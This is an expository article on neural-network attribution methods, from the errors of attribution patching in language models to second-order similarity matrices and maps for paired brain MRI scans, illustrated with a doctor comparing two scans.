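Zhang and Wang's results for neurons suggest that the neuron's own nonlinearity causes much of the error, although they argue that a component's nonlinearity matters little and that most of the error comes from the network after it. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when they swapped a neuron's value before its nonlinear function and 4.3% when they swapped it afterwards. In Pythia-2.8B, the errors were 35.4% and 6.2%. Both swaps send the same value to the rest of the network and so have the same true effect, which means the neuron's own function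 must account for most of the gap.

A correction based only on that function f, ½ f″(z)δ², also gave errors above 750%. But this formula leaves out how strongly the output depends on the neuron, so it gives the same correction whether the neuron has a large effect or none. Multiplying it by the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron's activation would have made the test fairer.

For attention heads, the errors more plausibly come from the later part of the network, but researchers haven't settled which part of it is responsible. Many suspected LayerNorm, an operation that rescales the activations at each position. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 to work without LayerNorm, and found that attribution patching was no more accurate on the resulting model.

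Attention weights may also cause gradient-based attributions to miss the effect of a swap. They come from a softmax, which is nearly flat when a weight is close to zero. If a head gives a word a weight of 1%, the gradient with respect to that word's score is tiny. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, the weight becomes large only once the score rises by about log(1/0.01), or 4.6. A swap that raises the score that far can have a big effect that the gradient misses. In that paper's measurements, however, holding the attention weights fixed preserved 90% of the effect of swapping a whole state, so most of the effect there doesn't seem to come from changes in attention weights.

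### Correcting estimates with a few measurements

Another approach is to measure the errors in some estimates and use them to correct the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors for one pair of prompts often have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, swaps a small sample of components, some with large estimates and some with small ones. It then adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate, and uses the remaining swaps to measure the components with the largest estimates.

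Suppose the errors in a sample of five are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.40. The median is 0.03, so every unchecked estimate goes up by 0.03. Using the mean, 0.10, would overcorrect nearly all of them because of one bad estimate. In the experiments, the median worked better than the mean in all nine settings.

On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP measured 256 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer. Its average error was 17% to 26% lower than that of a method that took the same time but measured only the neurons with the largest estimates. Its errors were also lower than those of the second-order correction and path averaging at the settings tested. The sample has to be representative, since using the median error from the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings, presumably because components with large effects also have unusual errors.

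Guided-AP isn't always worth using. On a subject-verb agreement task, measuring the 32 effects with the largest estimates was enough to reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect.

A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts. It reduced the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75% to 79%, but on the indirect-object task it raised the error for one model, Qwen2.5, by 52%. Learning these errors is also worthwhile only over hundreds or thousands of prompts. The doctor has one pair of scans, so only the version that works within a single pair would help her.

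### Two robot models with opposite results

Wulff and Cangelosi (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, 2026) tested attribution patching on two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They kept the images and changed the instruction, for example from "left" to "right". The output number was the error between the predicted movement and a recorded demonstration.

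The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 for the model GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The worst disagreements came from changes of direction. In several layers of π0.5, the estimates for these changes were close to zero or slightly positive while the measured effects were strongly negative, so a signed map based on those estimates would have shown the wrong sign.

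Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect. The output number may also contribute, because a prediction error is a squared distance and its gradient is small near a minimum, as with the distance Syed and colleagues warn about. This would matter most for a model that still predicts well after the instruction changes, and π0.5 was the less sensitive of the two. But both models used the same kind of output number, so this can't be the whole explanation. Good agreement on one network doesn't guarantee it on another, even when the two do the same job.

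### What carries over to image networks

Activation patching itself works on any network, and for images it may take little enough compute that no estimate is needed. A doctor mostly wants to know which places matter, so she can swap all the channels of a cell at once instead of one activation at a time. A 14 by 14 grid then needs 196 runs in each direction, and each run only has to go through the layers above the cut. The results are the exact effects of single swaps, though they need not add up to 1.7. She can also swap the whole left lung in one run, which includes the interactions within it.

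The error rates measured in language models can't be assumed to hold for convolutional image networks, which none of these studies tested. The size of the error depends on how much of the network comes after the swapped layer. After a ResNet's last feature map, only averaging and a linear layer remain, so gradient times difference gives the exact effect of every swap on a logit, and the effect of several swaps is the sum of their individual effects. In earlier layers, the errors could be larger or smaller than in GPT-2.

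The second-order correction is unlikely to help with the most common image networks. It relies on the gradient changing smoothly, but a network built from ReLUs, max-pooling and linear layers is piecewise linear. The second derivatives of a logit are zero except at the kinks where the pieces meet, so the correction adds nothing.

The reliability score R is misleading in this case. If the output is min(1, a) and a goes from 0 to 2, the true effect is 1 but the estimate is 2. H is zero at the start, so R is also zero, which would normally mean that the estimate is trustworthy. Explaining a probability instead of a logit would make R nonzero, but only because of the final softmax, so R would still not reflect the kinks. Path averaging handles kinks properly. The second-order methods may suit vision transformers and newer convolutional networks with smooth activation functions, but this needs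 testing.

Guided-AP doesn't assume smoothness, so it seems a better candidate for ReLU networks. It would help if the errors for many activations shared a sign there too, and a few dozen random swaps would show whether they do.

Swapping values after a ReLU rather than before should also help. If a unit goes from −3 to +1 before the ReLU, its estimated effect is zero because the ReLU's slope at −3 is zero. After the ReLU, the unit goes from 0 to 1, and the estimate multiplies that change by the gradient of the later layers.

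Swapping cells can create combinations that no scan would produce, such as half a lesion from September joined to clear tissue from March. Neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the scan, so a single swapped cell may be inconsistent with the cells around it. Swapping larger blocks reduces the length of the border relative to the area, but makes the location less precise. If a block has a large effect but none of its cells does on its own, the doctor can repeat the swaps in the other direction to find out whether the cells are redundant or only work together.

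## What changes when one network receives both inputs?

A network that takes both inputs produces only one output, so there is no output change to divide up. Suppose the hospital buys a network that compares two chest X-rays, and it gives the March and September scans a similarity of 0.8. Neither scan has a score of its own, so the doctor can't subtract one score from the other.

She can still create an output change by choosing a reference pair. If two copies of the March scan get a similarity of 1.0, replacing one copy with the September scan lowers it to 0.8. Dividing up that −0.2 with the methods from earlier sections explains what makes the scans different. If she instead uses two blank images with a similarity of 0 as the reference, the change is +0.8, and dividing it up explains what makes the scans similar.

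### Why one map per scan isn't enough

Many of these networks are Siamese encoders. They run the same encoder on both inputs, which turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding, and then compare the lists, often with a dot product. Suppose the first number measures shadow and the second measures fluid. If the March embedding is (2, 2) and the September embedding is (3, 3), the score is

2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12.

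Each 6 depends on both scans because it is the product of a March number and a September number. Gradient times activation assigns shares of 6 and 6 to the March numbers and again to the September numbers, so the shares add up to 24, twice the correct total. Halving them would fix the total but wouldn't show which parts of the scans match.

Suppose the March scan has the shadow in the left lung and the fluid in the right. In September they could be on the same sides or have swapped. The embedding records only the amounts, so the score is 12 either way:

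| Pair of regions | Same sides | Swapped sides |
|---|---|---|
| March left, September left | 6 | 0 |
| March left, September right | 0 | 6 |
| March right, September left | 0 | 6 |
| March right, September right | 6 | 0 |

The entries for any one lung add up to 6 in both columns, so separate maps of the two scans would look the same in both cases. Only the matrix, which has one entry for each pair of regions, distinguishes the two cases.

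The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) concludes that first-order methods, which give each feature a single share, do not suffice for similarity models. This is right if the aim is to find matches, but a first-order map is enough if the doctor keeps the March scan fixed and asks only about the September one. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) points out that second-order attributions add up to first-order ones, so she can also get this map by summing the entries of a second-order matrix.

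### Building the matrix

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended integrated gradients to two inputs. They worked with sentence transformers, language models that score how similar two texts are. For texts a and b, they choose reference inputs r and r′, made of padding tokens that carry no content, and start from

f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, r′) + f(r, r′).

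This is the interaction test from the section on path averaging, applied to two whole inputs instead of two activations. If every pair that includes a reference scores zero, only the f(a, b) term remains.

The expression also equals a double path integral. One path runs from r to a and the other from r′ to b, and the quantity to integrate is the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ. This describes how the effect of feature i in one text changes as feature j in the other changes. For a dot product of embeddings,

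∂²f/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ = Σₖ (∂eₖ/∂xᵢ at x) × (∂eₖ/∂yⱼ at y),

where eₖ is the k-th number in the embedding. One factor depends only on the first text and the other only on the second, so the double integral splits into two ordinary ones. With N steps on each path, the encoder has to process 2N points instead of N² combinations.

Each ordinary integral gives an integrated Jacobian, a table J of the average gradient of every embedding number with respect to every feature. The entry for features i and j is then

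Aᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) × (Σₖ Jᵃₖᵢ Jᵇₖⱼ) × (bⱼ − r′ⱼ).

All the entries add up to the similarity score. Two ten-token texts with 768 activations per token produce about 59 million entries, but summing the entries for each pair of tokens reduces them to a 10 by 10 table. In one example with a similarity score of 0.82, the table linked "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other, and "coffee" to "coffee".

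The padding used as a reference doesn't naturally score zero, so Möller and colleagues subtract the reference's embedding from every other embedding. They also replace the usual cosine similarity with a dot product, because cosine similarity is undefined for the reference's embedding, which is now all zeros. Both steps change the scores, so the model needs further training and the method can't exactly explain an off-the-shelf model.

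The adjustment lowered the best model's correlation with human similarity ratings by about 5 points, from 87.6 (out of 100) with cosine similarity to 82.6 with the dot product, which is what the matrix explains. Möller and colleagues call the drop modest, but their comparison uses cosine similarity for both models, which gives the adjusted model 85.9.

### Accuracy, cost and the choice of layer

The same calculation works at a hidden layer, with activations in place of the input features. Möller and colleagues measured how far the sum of the matrix was from the score:

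| Model | Layer | Steps | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 9 | 50 | 0.005 |
| S-MPNet | 7 | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| S-MPNet | Shallower than 7 | 2,500 | Not yet converging |
| RoBERTa-based | Input | 2,500 | 0.01 |

The two models are equally deep, so depth alone doesn't explain how many steps they need. These errors also test only completeness, not the individual entries.

The method takes much more computation than ordinary path averaging. A single output requires one backward pass at each step, but a Jacobian requires one for every number in the embedding at each step. With 768 numbers and 50 steps, each text takes 38,400 backward passes. Using a hidden layer reduces the computation because each pass stops at that layer instead of continuing to the input.

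The choice of layer also affects what the matrix shows. In one example, the matrices at layers 7 and 11 showed the word "poorly" lowering the similarity, but the matrix at the output layer did not. Across 1,000 test examples, 38% of the entries at layer 11 were negative, while 95% of those at the output layer were positive. The final embeddings presumably already account for much of the conflict between matches and mismatches.

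The largest entries alone don't reliably approximate the score. The top 5% added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the entries to bring the standard deviation below 5 points.

### Matching parts of images

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) had already built such matrices for images in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*. Their method, BiLRP, passes relevance backwards through the network from each embedding number, dividing each unit's relevance among the units below it, instead of using path averaging. It then combines the results for the two images in a similar sum over k.

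They tested BiLRP on a small network that counts matches between two sequences of six digits, where the correct matrix is known. BiLRP came closer to that matrix than a version based on plain gradients, which wrongly added negative entries. This is a rare test of individual entries, though on a very simple task.

With VGG16, the matrices showed some unexpected matches. Two frames of a football video had a high similarity score partly because of the corner flag behind the player, which hadn't moved. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the network recognised the player in both positions.

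Images also make the matrix large. A 128 by 128 image has 16,384 pixels, so two such images have about 268 million pixel pairs. Eberle and colleagues combine the pixels into 8 by 8 blocks, which leaves 65,536 pairs. They also project the embedding to 100 numbers to save time.

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) extended the 2023 method to images in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*. They applied it to CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. They use a black image and padding as references and assume that these score roughly zero. This assumption avoids retraining the model, but the entries add up to the score only approximately. They explain the second-to-last hidden layer with 50 steps.

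When an object's name was selected in the caption of a photo from the COCO collection, the patch with the largest attribution lay inside the object's box in 79% of cases, compared with 55% for a simpler gradient method. Removing the highest-ranked patches also lowered the similarity faster than it did with any of the four rival methods.

In another test, which comes closer to comparing two outputs, Moeller and colleagues swapped one object in a caption for a plausible but wrong one and ran CLIP again. The attribution between that word and the object's box fell in 95% of cases in a hand-checked set of 100 examples, and in 74% of cases in a larger set with automatically generated captions. The direction of the attributions therefore seems fairly reliable, but the test doesn't check their size. They also caution that a hidden position in a transformer isn't strictly tied to the input at the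 same position.

A matrix of this kind can't represent effects that belong to one input alone. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) includes these effects. It hides different sets of image patches and words, records the similarity each time, and describes the results with a constant, a term for each patch or word, and a term for each pair. This method seems preferable when the references don't score close to zero.

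### Holding the earlier brain scan fixed

For two scans of one patient, position is already known and the doctor mostly wants to know what changed, so she may not need a matrix. *Brain-PACE* (Maddox, Newman and colleagues, 2026) uses one map to explain a network of this kind. The network takes two MRI scans of a person's brain and estimates the number of years between them. Dividing the estimate by the true interval gives a pace of ageing, so a brain that seems to have aged four years in two has a pace of 2.

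The network was trained and tested on 3,143 pairs of scans from 792 healthy people, taken between 0.5 and 7.5 years apart. On the 81 people held out for testing, the estimate was off by 0.66 years on average. Further tests used two other healthy groups and 121 pairs of scans from 68 people with mild cognitive impairment, whose average pace was 1.33 after adjustment.

For the map, they keep the earlier scan fixed as the first input. The second input starts as a copy of the earlier scan and changes into the follow-up in 30 steps. Each voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) gets its change in brightness times the average gradient. The shares add up to

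f(earlier, follow-up) − f(earlier, earlier),

so the reference pair is the earlier scan twice. The estimate for two identical scans ought to be zero years, but the network never trained on intervals below six months. If it estimates 0.4 years for identical scans and 3.4 for the real pair, the shares add up to 3.0.

The map assigns exactly zero to any voxel with the same brightness in both scans. Scanner noise and imperfect alignment also change voxel brightness, so Maddox and colleagues' claim that this precisely isolates the structural changes behind the estimate seems too strong. If a fluid-filled ventricle grows, only the voxels at its edge change from tissue to fluid, so the map marks a thin shell around it. The unchanged voxels may still affect how strongly the network responds to that shell.

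### What the published map leaves out

The published brain map combines many pairs of scans, and each processing step removes something:

1. Maddox and colleagues average the maps from five versions of the network, then divide each pair's map by the sum of its absolute values. Every pair now counts equally, but the shares no longer add up to years.
2. They average the maps across pairs. A region that raises the estimate for half the pairs and lowers it equally for the rest disappears.
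3. They take the absolute value of the average, so the map can't show whether a change made the interval seem longer or shorter.
4. They smooth the result with a blur about 2 mm wide, which removes fine speckle and some detail.

The order of the last two steps affects the final map. In the earlier example of a lesion that moved between scans, neighbouring cells had shares of −5 and +6. Averaging them first gives 0.5, but taking absolute values first gives 5.5. Random misalignments should partly cancel in the average across pairs. But if growing ventricles push nearby tissue the same way in most people, the positive and negative shares remain in that average, and the final map shows a bright band that smoothing first would have mostly removed.

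The strongest areas included the frontal and temporal poles, the lateral occipital cortex and the brainstem. Maddox and colleagues conclude that the network relies on changes spread across the brain. The map supports this, but it doesn't show that shrinkage in any of these areas raised the estimate. Several of them lie at the brain's surface, where small errors in alignment or in removing the skull could contribute to the map. Mapping two scans taken on the same day would help separate these errors from ageing.

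### Moving Brain-PACE's map to a hidden layer

A hidden-layer version suits Brain-PACE well because the network subtracts one set of feature maps from the other. The later layers receive only this activation difference, d, so path averaging can run from zero to d. Two identical scans would give the later layers all-zero activations, so zero is a real baseline here, whereas it was an artificial one for Grad-CAM. The shares therefore have the same total as the voxel map, and the doctor can compare the two maps region by region.

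As with other hidden-layer maps, the main gains would probably be less noise than in a map of 5.7 million voxels and less computation per step. The map would also be easy to check by setting d to zero in one region and rerunning those layers, which gives the estimate the network would have made if the features there hadn't changed.

The drawback is again that the location is less certain, and unchanged voxels are no longer guaranteed a value of zero. The network also weights positions with a softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1, so a large change in one region can reduce the weight of another.

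Neither version is symmetric. Swapping the scans changes the sign of d, but the network can only output intervals from 0 to 8 years, so the shares won't just change sign as they did for the pneumonia classifier.

Maddox and colleagues also tried the more familiar design, in which a network estimates the brain's age from each scan separately and the change in output is the difference between the two ages. Its average error on the healthy test group was 0.81 years, compared with 0.66 for Brain-PACE, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. In people with cognitive impairment, however, Brain-PACE's pace correlated more strongly with tau, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease (0.59 against 0.27 in the posterior cingulate, one of the regions tested). It may therefore be worth giving up two separate outputs.

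### Why 0.58 and not 0.75?

Some networks judge the quality of a compressed photo by comparing it with the original. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020), Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues study one that gave a compressed photo of a lighthouse a score of 0.58. They choose another score, Q, rather than a reference pair, and ask why the network's score, P, isn't Q. They compute the gradient of (P − Q)² at the last convolutional layer and use it to weight the feature maps, much as Grad-CAM does.

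Ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted nearly the whole photo. The new map for "why 0.58, rather than 0.75?" highlighted the lighthouse, and the one for "why 0.58, rather than 1?" also included the cliff and parts of the sky. Prabhushankar and colleagues conclude that damage to the lighthouse lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.58.

The formula doesn't support such a specific conclusion. By the chain rule, the gradient of (P − Q)² is 2(P − Q) times the gradient of P. If P is the score of the whole photo, changing Q only rescales the map or reverses its sign, and can't move the highlight from one place to another. But the network scores the photo in patches, and if P is each patch's own score, the factor varies across the photo. With made-up patch scores:

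| Patch | Patch score | Factor for Q = 0.75 | Factor for Q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 0.40 | −0.70 | −1.20 |
| Sky | 0.85 | +0.20 | −0.30 |

The lighthouse scores below both targets, but the sky scores below only the target of 1. This would explain the published maps, which would then mostly show which patches score below Q. That is useful, but a plain map of patch scores would show it too. The evidence for image quality is also only two example photos, with no measure of accuracy.

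A score of 0.75 alone has no feature maps to subtract. To explain the gap between 0.58 and 0.75 with activation differences, one could compress the same photo more lightly until it scores 0.75, then run the network on each version paired with the original. Path averaging between the two versions' hidden activations would divide up the change of −0.17. Using the original in place of the lighter version would explain the whole loss of quality.
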